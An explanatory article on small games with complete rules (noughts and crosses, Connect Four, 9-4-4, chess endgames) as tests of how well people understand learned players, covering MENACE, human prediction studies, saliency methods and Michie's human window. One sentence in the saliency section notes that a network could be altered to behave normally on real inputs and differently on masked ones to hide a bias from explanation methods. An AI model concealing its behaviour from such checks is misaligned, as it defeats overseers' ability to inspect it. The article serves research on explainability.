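# Small games with complete rules as tests of how well people understand learned game-playing systems

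## What is a small fully specified game, and what does it mean to understand a learned player?

A learned player is a program that learned to play a game from data or practice, without a hand-written strategy. The best-known learned players beat the strongest humans at chess and Go. Researchers also train them on much smaller games, such as noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) and Connect Four, often to study how well people understand the player, with little concern for how strong it is. This research is part of explainable AI, the field that tries to make the decisions of AI systems understandable. People watch a learned player, some of them with information about why it moves as it does, and the researchers then measure how well they understand it.

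Games of this kind are fully specified, which means their rules determine the positions, legal moves, outcomes and goal without any need for judgement.

### The parts of a game

Noughts and crosses has all the parts in a simple form. A position is a pattern of noughts, crosses and empty squares on a three-by-three board. A legal move puts the player's own mark in an empty square. The move fully determines the transition, meaning the step from one position to the next, because it adds that mark and changes nothing else. Play stops when one side has three in a row or the board is full. The outcome is a win, a loss or a draw, and the goal is to win.

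Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, describes the same parts as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice. The model consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, the probability P that an action in one state leads to another given state, a reward R for each such step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. In board games without dice, every move leads to one known position, so P is 1 for that position. The discount factor is also 1, so a late win counts as much as an early one, and R is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw or for any move before the end. The model assumes that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action. This holds exactly in noughts and crosses, since the order in which the marks were made doesn't matter.

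Each of the nine squares in tic-tac-toe can be empty or hold a cross or a nought, which gives 3⁹ = 19,683 patterns. Most of these cannot occur in play (five crosses and no noughts, for instance), which leaves 5,478 legal positions, or 765 if rotations and mirror images count as one. There are far more games than positions, because different orders of moves can lead to the same board. *Generalised agent for solving higher board states of tic tac toe* (2022) gives 255,168 valid games. The larger figure of 362,880 (9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1) includes sequences that continue after somebody has won.

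Noughts and crosses is the smallest interesting MNK game, a type of game in which K pieces in a row win on an M by N board. According to *God numbers for Graphs, Games and Groups* (2026), the first player can force a win at five in a row on a 15 by 15 board, while five in a row is a draw on 7 by 7 and 8 by 8 boards. The version that matters most for research on human understanding is 9-4-4, four in a row on a 9 by 4 board, which *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) used in a laboratory study. A newcomer can learn its rules in a minute, and a game lasts at most 36 moves because the board has 36 squares, but the crude count of positions that gave 19,683 for noughts and crosses gives 3³⁶ here, or about 1.5 × 10¹⁷.

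### How a program comes to play

A policy is the rule a player uses to pick a move in each position. It may specify a single move or assign a probability to each legal move. A value is the player's own estimate of how well a position or a move will turn out.

Such estimates can be wrong, but in a small game anyone with a computer can check them, because the rules determine the result under best play. The calculation works backwards from finished games, where the outcome is known. A position is as good for a player as the best position they can move to or, on the opponent's turn, the worst position the opponent can move to. Looking ahead in this way is called search. If the search reaches the end of every line of play, the game is solved and perfect moves can be looked up. In larger games, a program has to stop the search early and use its own estimate in place of the real outcome.

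Reinforcement learning produces a policy through practice. The program plays, receives a reward at the end, and changes its policy to make moves that led to good outcomes more likely. It also has to occasionally try moves that look worse, or it may never find that one of them is better.

### A policy made of beads

The whole process is visible in a machine that Donald Michie built out of matchboxes in the early 1960s, when he had no easy access to a computer. He called it MENACE, for Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine. In *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning*, Michie (1963) explains that each box stood for one position the opening player could face and had a drawing of that position on the front. Each box held coloured beads, with one colour for each square open to a move. To choose a move, the operator found the box for the current position, shook it and tilted it.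 The colour of the first bead to reach a V-shaped partition at the front determined the square.

MENACE learned after each game. If it had lost, the operator did not return the bead drawn from each box used in that game. After a draw, the operator returned each bead with one extra of the same colour, and after a win, with three extra. Boxes for early moves started with more beads per colour than boxes for late moves (four for the opening, one for the fourth move), so a single result changed the late moves most. Michie reasoned that later choices were probably more responsible for the outcome.

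Symmetry reduces the nine possible openings to three: a corner, the middle of an edge and the centre. The opening box holds four beads for each, twelve in all, so the chance of a corner opening starts at 4 in 12, or 33%. One win after a corner opening raises it to 7 in 15, about 47%, while one loss instead would lower it to 3 in 11, about 27%.

Anyone can inspect MENACE's policy by pulling out the drawer for a position, counting the beads and working out the probability of every move. Michie used 287 boxes. In *Machine Learning Explained*, the roboticist Brooks reports that his simulation of the machine had 304, the same number others have counted when rebuilding it, and 1,087 separate bead counts to adjust.

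A person can read these numbers without understanding them. Brooks points out that MENACE does not represent the idea of "three in a row". Each box learns separately, so learning to complete a diagonal in one position does not help in a different position with the same diagonal open. People can apply the same idea to both positions. Brooks also tested a player with two rules simple enough for a child to follow. It completed a row whenever it could, otherwise blocked the opponent's row, and moved at random when neither rule applied. It won 86% of its games against a random opponent, the same share that MENACE won after 4,000 training games against a random opponent. None of MENACE's boxes contains either rule. Two decades after MENACE, Michie's *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning* (1982) added intelligibility to the user to the goals of machine learning.

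A neural network for the same game stores its policy in weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. It takes the contents of the nine squares as numbers, multiplies and adds them in layers using the weights, and outputs a score for each square. Each entry in a table such as MENACE's applies to one move in one position, whereas a network uses the same weights to score moves in many positions. This is why a network can respond sensibly to a position it wasn't trained on, and also why nobody can point to the weight that represents a corner opening.

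The learned player in the 9-4-4 study was a network of this kind, with eight layers. For each of the 36 squares, it estimated the percentages of wins, losses and draws that would follow from a move there. The value of a square was its win percentage minus its loss percentage, and the player chose the square with the highest value. These outputs are as easy to read as beads, but the computation that produces them from the board is harder to follow. For noughts and crosses, one could run a network on all 5,478 positions and list every move it would make, which would give something like Michie's boxes. The same list for 9-4-4 would be far too long for anybody to read.

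Search can hide a network's policy still further. DeepMind's AlphaZero has a network that supplies both a policy and a value, which guide a search through possible continuations. The search favours moves that have done well so far and moves that the network rates highly but the search has seldom visited. The program then chooses a move based on how often the search visited each one. A spectator may therefore see excellent moves from a program whose network would have chosen badly without the search. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, identified failures in AlphaZero's policy and value networks that the search disguised. The related paper *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) covers noughts and crosses, a four-by-four version of it and Connect Four.

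### The game, good play and the player

When somebody claims to understand a learned player, the claim can refer to three different things.

There are three things to understand: the game, good play, and the particular player. Understanding the game means knowing which moves are legal and who has won, and the rules settle every such question. Understanding good play means knowing which move is best in a position and what result it secures. The rules imply these answers without stating them, and a computer can find them if it can search the game to the end. Understanding the particular player includes knowing its habits and errors. These come from its training, so they can't be worked out from the rules or by a perfect search.

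Knowing noughts and crosses perfectly is not enough to predict how a particular copy of MENACE will play. Brooks trained simulated copies for 4,000 games each against different opponents, using the same boxes and the same rules for adding and removing beads. The copy trained against a flawless opponent learned to draw with it every time. Against an opponent that made a quarter of its moves at random, that copy won only 38% of its games, while a copy trained on that opponent won 56%. The first copy had never won a game in training, which is probably why it had not learned to exploit mistakes. A copy trained against random play lost 72% of its games to the flawless opponent.

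Each kind of understanding also needs its own ground truth, meaning the correct answer to check a belief against. For the game, this is the rulebook; for good play, the result of a search; and for the player, what it does or the values it computes. If a spectator predicts the best move but the player blunders, the spectator is right about good play and wrong about the player.

### Explanations, mental models and feedback

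People understand a player by forming a mental model of how it works. Koujalgi and colleagues describe people as "executing" such models in their heads to predict what a system will do, including in situations they have not seen. Even a crude model, such as "it tends to play in the centre", can be useful.

An explanation is information shown to a person about why a learned player acts as it does, usually to improve the person's mental model of the player. In board games, it may be highlighted squares, sentences or the player's own scores for its moves. The 9-4-4 study showed the same scores in three ways: one display plotted them over the course of the game, one drew a small chart in each square of the board, and one sorted the squares from best to worst.

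Feedback is the praise, correction, demonstration or comparison that a person gives to change what a learner does. MENACE's operator gave only the result at the end of each game, which was a win, a draw or a loss. A teacher who wants to correct a particular bad move needs to know more about both good play and the mistakes this player tends to make.

### The usual experiment

Most experiments have three stages. Participants first learn the game and the interface in a tutorial. They then observe a learned player, some with explanations and some without. Finally, they take a test, and the researchers compare the groups.

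For the 9-4-4 study, Koujalgi and colleagues recruited 86 people, none of them computer science students, for two-hour sessions. They randomly assigned each participant to one of eight groups, which saw no explanation, one of the three displays, two of them, or all three. In the tutorial, participants played a game against a program called Green and then watched Green play another program. Next they watched a new player, Sky, in three games against three opponents, and could step through the moves and rewind. In the following game, after each side had moved once, participants began predicting which square Sky would take next and explaining why. They saw Sky's actual move and its new scores only after answering.

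This kind of test is a prediction task. Other experiments ask people to rank several players, find a player's faults, give it feedback, or play the game themselves. Many also ask people to rate their own understanding or trust. These tests measure different things. Someone whose own play improves after seeing explanations has learned about good play, but perhaps nothing about the player. Even prediction is ambiguous when the player is strong, because a participant can score well by working out the best move and assuming the player will choose it. Positions where the player departs from good play help distinguish knowledge of the player from knowledge of good play.

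### From four choices to millions of screens

The size of a game can be measured in at least two ways, by the number of choices at each turn and by the number of positions. Researchers can design a game with very few choices. In Four Towers, a game from Anderson and colleagues, a tank sits in the middle of a map and attacks one of four quadrants. Their 124 participants watched it make 14 decisions and tried to predict each one. Familiar games cover the rest of the range of sizes.

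| Game | Choices at a turn | Positions | What computers can establish about good play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | 9 at most | 5,478 | Solved: a draw |
| Connect Four | 7 at most | about 4.5 × 10¹² | Solved: the first player wins |
| 9-4-4 | 36 at most | below 1.5 × 10¹⁷ | Exact results wherever search reaches the end |
| Draughts (8 by 8) | about 3 | about 10¹⁸ | Solved: a draw |
| Chess | about 35 | about 10⁴⁴ | Estimates, and exact results in endgames with few pieces |
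| Go (19 by 19) | about 250 | about 10¹⁷⁰ | Estimates |

Chess endgames are near the small end of the range, unlike chess as a whole. When only a few pieces are left, a database can store perfect play for every position, and a researcher can check a person's move against it, as in noughts and crosses.

Arcade games are harder to classify. Their program code fixes the rules completely, and the player has only a few joystick movements to choose from. But a learned player often receives the raw screen as its input, and the number of possible screens is far too large for any table. Researchers have no practical way to look up the best action at each instant, so they mostly judge play by the score. Strategy games such as StarCraft are at the large end of the range, and their players also cannot see the whole map. Koujalgi and colleagues cite a figure of about 10²⁶ legal actions at every step for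 DeepMind's version of StarCraft, and Plaat gives a conservative estimate of 10¹⁶⁸⁵ positions.

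## Why do researchers choose small games?

Researchers can run experiments on any game in this range, and some use StarCraft, but those who work with lay participants mostly choose games near the small end. They do so partly because participants have limited time and attention, and partly because ground truth is much easier to get when a computer can play a game to its end thousands of times.

### Time, control and intuition

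Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to study a real-time strategy game, a type of war game in which both sides act continuously, but thought the publicly available ones would confound a laboratory study. These games put people under time pressure, involve complex concepts and contain a huge number of decisions, so two participants might respond differently for reasons unrelated to the explanations they saw. Spectators also become engrossed in the action and miss the events researchers want to ask about. The team therefore built Four Towers, where every participant could consider the same 14 decisions.

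Each session lasted about two hours, even though the rules were simple. It began with a 20-minute tutorial and three practice decisions. Participants then had up to 12 minutes for the first decision and up to 8 for each later one. They probably spent little of this time on the rules, since they also had to learn the displays and write down their reasoning.

Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?*, chose 9-4-4 mainly for experimental control. Most people already know noughts and crosses, and for a program, this larger version is much like Go but with far simpler rules. Koujalgi and colleagues add that its strategy is easier to understand, which makes tasks accessible to laypeople and short enough for a laboratory. Both teams mention that every game ends because the board eventually fills up.

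Small games take little computing power to simulate. Dodge and colleagues trained their network on 125,000 games against an opponent that moved at random, and it ran at interactive speed on consumer hardware. It beat the random opponent 98.2% of the time. The team describes it as nowhere near optimal, but considered it good enough because its scores made sensible explanations. Other researchers can also reuse the code. Koujalgi and colleagues adapted it, as did a product team described in *"Over-the-Hood" AI Inclusivity Bugs* (2025). This reuse makes results easier to compare, but it also means that several of them depend on the same network design and displays.

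Small games also make it easy to show everyone identical positions. Koujalgi and colleagues controlled the randomness so that all participants saw the same moves, and kept them at the same pace by locking the screens until a researcher gave the room a password. But using a small game does not guarantee this control. In the earlier study by Dodge and colleagues, ten participants chose which players to watch against each other, and the players picked their moves partly at random, so different people could see quite different games.

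The last reason is that a correct intuition about a game saves teaching time, although it also makes it harder to tell whether someone understands the player or just knows good play. Dodge and colleagues cite an observation that people expect three in a row to be good and happen to be right. But on a four-by-four Othello board, the player who moves first loses under best play, according to *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026), so anyone who assumes that moving first is an advantage is wrong. Beginners' intuitions are also shallow. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* contrasts a model of intuitive reasoning with a model of an expert who looks about five moves ahead, and its title gives the conclusion.

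Psychologists also use this board, which is four in a row on a 4 by 9 grid. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* describes the game as far more complex than the usual tasks in psychology, yet simple enough to model. Its data came from a mobile app and cover 10.9 million games by 1.2 million users over about eight months. Researchers who use 9-4-4 can therefore compare a learned player with a detailed record of how ordinary people play.

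### Where the correct answers come from

Exhaustive search gives the strongest guarantee. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming* uses the largest boards on which a computer could still check the whole game. One is a Connect Four board with four columns and five rows, where three in a row wins. It has 195,472 reachable positions, and a computer can test a network's move in every one where the game isn't over.

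The standard board, with seven columns and six rows, takes more ingenuity to solve. James Allen solved the game in 1988, and Victor Allis did so independently 15 days later. Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware*, went further and produced a table that gives the result of every position. His program works forwards from the empty board and collects all the positions that can occur after each move, up to the 42nd. It then works backwards from the full boards and marks each position as a win, a draw or a loss for the player to move.

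The program saves memory by handling whole sets of positions at once, in a compressed form called a binary decision diagram. The calculation took 47 hours on one processor core with 128 GB of memory, and the table takes up 89.6 GB. The result confirms that the first player can force a win by starting in the centre. If the opponent holds out as long as possible, the win comes on the 41st move, counting both sides' moves.

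A table of this kind covers positions that arise only after a blunder, which matters because people and learned players both blunder often. But the table records only a win, draw or loss, so a move that wins at once and a move that wins 20 moves later look equally good. *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024) deliberately treats them as equal, whereas Böck adds a search for the fastest win. A researcher who grades people's moves has to decide whether a slow win counts as a mistake.

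Exhaustive search soon becomes impractical as boards grow. Adding one row to Connect Four multiplies the number of positions by about 36, and Böck's program needed almost two days just to count them. The 9-4-4 board has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions, about 2,600 times the total for standard Connect Four.

Endgame tables apply the backward method to part of a larger game. In chess, the calculation starts from checkmates with only a few pieces on the board and works back to every position with those pieces. The answers are exact, but the tables don't cover openings or crowded middlegames.

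A program can estimate the value of any position with random playouts, in which it plays the game to its end with random moves several times and counts the results. Dodge and colleagues used ten playouts per move to produce the percentages their network learned from. With only ten, the standard error is about 16 percentage points for a move that wins half of all random games. More playouts would reduce this error, but they would still measure success under random play, which can make a terrible move look reasonable. If a move lets the opponent win immediately by taking one particular square out of 20, a competent opponent will always take it, but a random one will take it only 1 time in 20.

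A round-robin tournament measures the strength of whole players. Dodge and colleagues needed a true ranking of six players, their trained network and five deliberately damaged copies, so they had every pair play 1,000 games. The resulting ranking is reliable for that group of opponents but may not hold for others. The fourth-placed player won 2,017 of its 5,000 games and the fifth-placed player won 1,474. But against an opponent that moved at random, the fifth won 81.4% of its games and the fourth only 73.0%, a gap too large to be chance in samples of 1,000 games. A participant who ranked the fifth player above the fourth would be wrong according to the tournament, even though the fifth is better at beating a weak opponent.

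### Explanation methods that play Connect Four

Researchers can also use games to test explanations without human participants. In *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning*, Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta (2022) tested saliency methods this way. These methods score each part of a network's input by how much it mattered to the output, so in a board game they produce a set of highlighted pieces. They argue that human judgements of these highlights are expensive and ambiguous, because when the highlights look odd, people cannot tell whether the method is bad or the network really does reason oddly.

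The mathematics comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide a joint payoff fairly among the members of a group. A characteristic function ν assigns a value to every subset of the members. Here the members are the pieces on the board. The network selects a move when given the full board, and ν(S) is the probability it assigns to that same move when given only the colours of the pieces in S.

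The Shapley value of a piece is its average contribution when the colours become visible one at a time. With t pieces on the board, the value of piece i is

φᵢ = (1/t!) × Σ [ν(P ∪ {i}) − ν(P)]

where the sum covers all t! possible orders and P is the set of pieces that come before i in each order. Take an invented example with two pieces. The probability of the move is 0.2 with no colours visible, 0.5 with only A, 0.3 with only B and 0.9 with both. If A comes first, it adds 0.3, and if it comes second, it adds 0.6, so its Shapley value is 0.45. The value of B is 0.25, the average of 0.4 and 0.1. Together they account for the whole rise from 0.2 to 0.9. Shapley values are the only way of sharing out the total that satisfies four conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable members get equal shares, a member that never contributes gets nothing, and the shares for a sum of two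 games are the sums of the shares.

An ordinary network has no characteristic function, because it expects a complete input. Many methods therefore blank out part of the input or fill it with noise. The network then receives an input unlike anything in its training, so its output may mean very little. Wäldchen and colleagues describe an algorithm that searched a photograph of a bird for the smallest set of pixels that kept the network's answer at "bird" while the rest were random. The chosen pixels formed the outline of a bird's head that was not in the photograph. Somebody could also deliberately alter a network to behave normally on real inputs and differently on the artificial ones, and so hide a bias from the explanation method.

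The researchers solved this by training networks on incomplete boards from the beginning. They hid the colours of some pieces but always showed which squares were occupied, so the network could still tell which moves were legal. One network trained with full information, one with up to half the colours hidden, and one with up to all of them hidden. The second, PI-50, still played well. In a game between two perfect players, it gave its highest probability to the optimal move 39 times out of 41, and the researchers could not beat it. It also played worse as more colours were hidden. This makes the test possible, because a method that reveals the colours of more useful pieces should lead to better play.

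In the tournament, each side combined a saliency method with PI-50, which chose the moves. The method used the whole board to score the pieces by their importance for the move PI-50 would make with full information. It then revealed the colours of the top-scoring half to PI-50, which chose a move from that information alone. The other side then did the same with a different method. Each pair of methods played 1,000 games, with a draw counting as half a win.

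Gradient, the simplest method, measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each input, and SmoothGrad averages this over noisy copies of the board. DeepShap, GuidedBackprop, LRP and DeepTaylor pass importance scores backwards through the network using different rules. Frank-Wolfe, named after an optimisation algorithm, searches for a small set of pieces that preserves the network's confidence in its move. For comparison, one masker revealed the whole board and another chose pieces at random. Wäldchen and colleagues give the win rates in their slides.

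| Masker | Against the whole board | Against DeepShap | Against random pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepShap | 26.3% | – | 87.1% |
| GuidedBackprop | 25.4% | 50.2% | 86.1% |
| Frank-Wolfe | 29.4% | 50.1% | 84.8% |
| Gradient | 21.7% | 42.7% | 81.9% |
| DeepTaylor | 22.6% | 43.3% | 80.5% |
| LRP | 16.7% | 39.2% | 81.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 11.3% | 25.9% | 67.6% |
| Random pieces | 6.5% | 13.0% | – |

DeepShap, GuidedBackprop and Frank-Wolfe are effectively tied at the top. Gradient, DeepTaylor and LRP form a second group. SmoothGrad is clearly the worst of the real methods, possibly because the noisy copies it makes of the input are not valid boards.

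A second test used positions where PI-50 was at least 90% sure of a winning move. The researchers assumed that the pieces completing the line of four were the true reason for the move, and checked whether each method's three highest-scoring pieces were among them. DeepShap and GuidedBackprop did well again, but Frank-Wolfe did badly because it often picked pieces that pointed to the right move for some other reason. Gradient and LRP, which lost to Frank-Wolfe in the tournament, were better at finding the winning line. So a method can supply information that leads to good moves without identifying why the network made its move.

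Shapley values did much worse than several quicker methods with less theory behind them. The estimates used about 26,500 random orders per position, including only orders that kept at least half the colours visible, and found at least two of the three pieces on at least 75% of the boards. Training the network on hidden colours had not completely solved the original problem either. When more than half the colours were missing, the network often gave essentially random outputs, perhaps because there is no clear best move when so little is known.

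The approach works for games such as Connect Four, Hex and Go, where knowing which spaces are occupied is enough to find a legal move. In chess, legality also depends on the type and colour of each piece. The researchers expect the approach to be difficult to extend to real-world tasks and recommend their set-up mainly for evaluating saliency methods.

These results don't show that highlighted pieces help people. The network that received the highlights was trained on boards with missing colours and needed the masker to supply that information. A person can already see every colour on a Connect Four board, so highlights only direct their attention. They might ignore the highlights or draw the wrong conclusion from them, and neither would change the win rate between networks. Researchers need human participants to test whether highlights help. In *State2Explanation* (2023), people played three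 scored games of Connect Four, watched a trained player with or without explanations, and then played three more.

### Newer tests with known answers

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) uses Minesweeper on a four-by-four grid with two mines to check its explanations. Its method separately explains the player's moves, the score it will actually get and the score it predicts. The puzzle is small enough for a reader to work out which revealed number matters most and compare that with the method's answer.

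*A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) provides a different kind of ground truth. It presents a fully specified version of the Atari games console through which explanation methods can trace the effect of each input, so researchers can compare an explanation with a known mechanism. The paper criticises earlier saliency work on Atari players for lacking such a check. In one well-known case from 2018, the researchers verified only a feature they had inserted themselves. Later experiments that altered the game, for instance by mirroring the wall of bricks in Breakout, showed that popular saliency explanations often did not hold up. However, a method that passes the console test could still fail on a trained network, because the console's mechanism is not learned.

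In chess, the best available standard is usually a strong engine. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) asked language models to explain why the engine Stockfish prefers one move to another. Each explanation had to be a small program that checks for a feature on the board. A good feature should appear in new positions that follow the better move and be absent from those where the advantage is gone. "Black has a pawn on d6" may separate the examples a model has seen, but it does little to explain why one side is better. A feature's score was its lowest accuracy across three groups of unseen positions. Eight models averaged 3.1% to 17.3% when asked directly and reached 17.4% to 29.6% with a method that first builds a collection of generally useful features.

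Press and Golubev also checked their score against people. Fifteen titled chess players made 232 choices between pairs of explanations and preferred the higher-scoring one 60.8% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 49.8% to 71.5%. The figure rose to 77.5% on questions where everyone agreed, with an even wider interval. The automatic score therefore seems to track expert preference, but only loosely. It also concerns good play as judged by Stockfish, and Press and Golubev state that they do not measure whether an explanation matches the engine's internal reasoning.

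### What the choice costs

A familiar game is quick to teach, but it can leave participants with nothing to learn. Most adults can already avoid losing at noughts and crosses, so even an excellent explanation could hardly improve their results. One team therefore disguised it as an unfamiliar "Island Game". A pre-test like the one in *State2Explanation* at least shows how much participants could still improve.

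Researchers face a similar problem when they simplify positions within a harder game. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) used relatively basic chess puzzles that contained only the tactic being taught, had a single correct answer and required two moves from the participant. This makes grading easy and isolates one concept, but anyone who already knows the tactic may solve the puzzle without help, and solving it is little evidence of how people cope when they must weigh competing considerations.

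A small game can also produce questions that are too hard. In the 9-4-4 prediction task, 10 of the 86 participants got the first prediction right, 3 the second, 3 the third and 80 the fourth. With roughly 30 open squares, blind guessing would produce about 3 correct answers per question, so participants did no better than chance on the second and third. Koujalgi and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the explanation groups when they counted answers simply as right or wrong. Showing everyone the same positions removed a source of variation between participants, but it made this problem worse because the whole comparison depended on four positions. Three of them could barely distinguish between participants, since almost everyone got the same question right or wrong.

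## Can a learned rule be correct and still make no sense to experts?

Researchers first studied this question systematically with chess endgames, between the 1970s and the 1990s. By then, endgame tables could cover endings with three or four pieces, and strong players had studied many of the same endings for generations. Donald Michie, the inventor of MENACE, led much of the work. Most of the learned rules only classify a position, for example as won or not won for White, which is easier than choosing a move.

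### Strong players against a perfect table

In the 1970s, Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories computed a table of about 4 million entries that gave the best play for both sides in king and queen against king and rook. The queen's side can force a win from almost every position, and chess masters thought this was easy. At a conference in Toronto in 1977, Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence champion, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion, tried to win against a program that defended with the table. They failed repeatedly and asked for the main ideas behind the defence. Michie, quoted in van Emden and Vellino's *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, explains that neither the program nor Thompson could supply them. The table listed moves, not goals or themes that a player could learn.

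The grandmaster Walter Browne also took up the challenge in 1977. Jansen (1992), in *Using Knowledge about the Opponent in Game-Tree Search*, checked both of his games against a table. Browne started from one of the hardest positions, where the win takes 31 moves against the best defence, and had 50 moves to finish. In the first game he made 12 mistakes that added 23 moves, so he would have needed 54. After a week of preparation he tried again, made another 12 mistakes that added 19 moves, and won on exactly the 50th. Jansen doubts that Browne improved much, because the two games ran a similar course for 30 moves and he may have been lucky at the end. ChessBase's *How God plays chess* describes Browne only as a prominent victim and places the challenges in the early 1980s, which is a reason to prefer the move-by-move record to the recollections.

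Jansen also analysed 24 games between masters that reached this ending. The players with the queen made 79 errors in 245 moves and lost an average of 0.72 moves of progress per turn. They still won every game because the defenders played even worse, losing an average of 0.83 moves per turn. This probably explains why masters believed the ending was easy. Against a perfect defence, players at this level would need about four times the minimum number of moves.

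The masters had most trouble when the win was about 7 to 15 moves away. Closer to the end they could calculate everything, and further away there were more good moves to choose from. In between they relied on rules of thumb, some of which work only in part of the ending. For instance, giving check improves the chance of finding a best move when the win is fewer than 10 moves away or more than 28, but not in between. Jansen also charted how the length of the win changes as the queen moves. Many of the numbers looked random, and he could find no explanation for them shorter than a large part of the search. An ending this irregular may have no short, exact description for anyone to learn.

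### How ID3 turns positions into a tree

A program that learned from the positions in a table like Thompson's could at least produce something shorter than the table. In the late 1970s, the computer scientist Ross Quinlan wrote one called ID3, which *Induction of Decision Trees* (Quinlan, 1986) describes in detail. ID3 produces a decision tree, a branching series of tests that ends in a verdict such as "lost" or "safe".

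A chess expert first has to choose the attributes, which are questions to ask about each position, such as whether the rook attacks the knight. Each question has only a few possible answers, and each position becomes a list of those answers. Many positions have identical lists, so there are far fewer lists than positions. In *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, Shapiro (1983) reduced 209,718 positions from one ending to 3,196 lists.

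ID3 then looks for the attribute that best separates the outcomes. It measures how mixed a group of positions is by its entropy,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the share of positions that are lost. H is 1 for an even mixture and 0 if every position has the same outcome. For each attribute, ID3 divides the group according to the answers, works out H for each part, and takes the average weighted by size. The attribute with the lowest average becomes the first test in the tree.

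Suppose a group has four lost and four safe positions, so H is 1. One attribute splits it into a part with four lost positions and one safe one, where H is 0.72, and a part with three safe positions, where H is 0. The weighted average is 0.45. A second attribute leaves two lost and two safe positions on each side, so the average stays at 1. ID3 picks the first attribute. The three safe positions need no more tests, and the program repeats the procedure on the other five until each group contains only one outcome.

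If there are many positions, ID3 starts with a small sample. It builds a tree, looks for positions outside the sample that the tree gets wrong, adds some of them to the sample and builds a new tree. It stops when it finds no more exceptions. Sometimes two positions have the same value for every attribute but different outcomes. No tree can then separate them, and the expert has to supply another attribute. A tree with no exceptions among all the legal positions is correct for the whole ending. The procedure does not favour tests that a chess player would think of, or an order that a player would find natural.

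Quinlan tried ID3 on seven increasingly difficult problems from the chess endgame of king and rook against king and knight. The third has 647 cases described by seven attributes, and the knight's side is lost in 34 of them and safe in the rest. ID3's tree classifies every case correctly and has 20 endpoints. In *Structured and Unstructured Induction with EDAGs*, Gaines rewrites the tree as a general rule with exceptions: the knight's side is safe unless the rook attacks both the king and the knight along one line and the distances between the pieces meet two further conditions. A player can follow this rule even with the distances spelled out, but a branch-by-branch description of the tree would be very tedious. Some of the difficulty in understanding the tree therefore comes from its format and not from the chess.

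Gaines quotes Quinlan's account of a case Michie described, in which ID3 produced a decision tree for a chess ending from the complete set of positions. The tree was entirely correct and efficient to run, but chess experts found it "just a total blackout" and couldn't make sense of any part of it. Michie and Quinlan both concluded that such a tree does not count as knowledge. The case shows that a correct rule can baffle people who know the subject well, but Quinlan's account is only an anecdote. He doesn't say how many experts looked at the tree or how long they spent on it, and nobody compared their answers with those of experts who had a different description of the same ending.

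### The human window

Michie used the idea of a "human window", which gave his 1982 paper its subtitle, to explain what kind of description would have worked. As van Emden and Vellino explain it, a usable description must be both intelligible, so that a person can see why it gives the right answer, and executable, so that a person can apply it to a position mentally or with simple aids.

A complete table is executable, since anyone could print it and look up a move, but it isn't intelligible, because the entries don't include reasons for the moves. A search program is short, and a person can easily check that it is correct, but it isn't executable because nobody can carry out the search. Other programs fall between these extremes and use some memory and some calculation, for example by grouping positions into types and giving a plan for each. The human window is the part of this range where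 a description is both intelligible and executable, though it may not exist for some tasks.

Both extremes are far beyond human limits. Thompson's table has 4 million entries, while Shapiro cites an estimate that a grandmaster knows about 50,000 chess patterns in total. Reading the table at one entry per second would take 46 days without a break. When people search, they lose track after a few turns, but a win in 31 moves involves 61 turns by the two sides. Even with only two reasonable choices at each turn, there would be 2⁶¹ lines of play, or about 2 × 10¹⁸.

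Shapiro also found that people could understand and apply a decision tree if it had no more than about seven tests and was linear, meaning that each test either gives the answer or leads to a single next test. Michie designed a rule language, CDL-1, to accept only expressions of this kind. The limit of seven came from building rules with chess experts, not from a controlled test of readers, so it is best treated as a working limit.

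The window does not fully explain the "blackout". ID3's tree was far smaller than a table and needed far less calculation than a search, but the experts still could not understand it. A description of manageable size can still be hard to understand if, for example, its tests correspond to nothing a player would recognise.

Michie often cited a steel mill run by the Dutch company Hoogovens, where productivity fell in 1975 after the company introduced a highly automated control system. The operators could override the computer but did not understand its behaviour. At first they were tempted to intervene when it was working well. Later they stood back and intervened too late when something went wrong. Michie feared the same problem in air traffic control and nuclear power stations, and chose chess endgames as a safe place to study it.

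### Splitting the problem into named concepts

Alen Shapiro, working in Michie's group in Edinburgh, had experts divide up a problem before running ID3 on any examples. He called the method structured induction, and published early work on chess endings with Timothy Niblett in 1982. The expert starts by naming the few factors that decide whether White wins. Each factor that a short piece of code can check becomes an attribute. Each of the others becomes a sub-problem with its own attributes, examples and small decision tree, and the expert divides it further if necessary.

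Shapiro's harder ending was king and pawn against king and rook, with White to move and the pawn one step from becoming a queen. White can force a win in 129,825 of the 209,718 legal positions. Shapiro knew of no written rules for this ending, and the masters he consulted thought nobody could write them unaided.

The top level of his solution has five tests. White wins if it can safely capture the rook. Otherwise, White fails to win if Black controls the square where the pawn would promote, if White is in stalemate, if Black can delay the promotion, or if Black has a good threat of a skewer, which is an attack on the king that wins a piece behind it once the king moves. If none of these applies, White wins. A smaller tree determines whether Black can delay the promotion, with tests for threats such as checkmate or a double attack. According to Gaines, the full solution has nine trees, 36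 basic attributes and 122 nodes. It classifies every position correctly.

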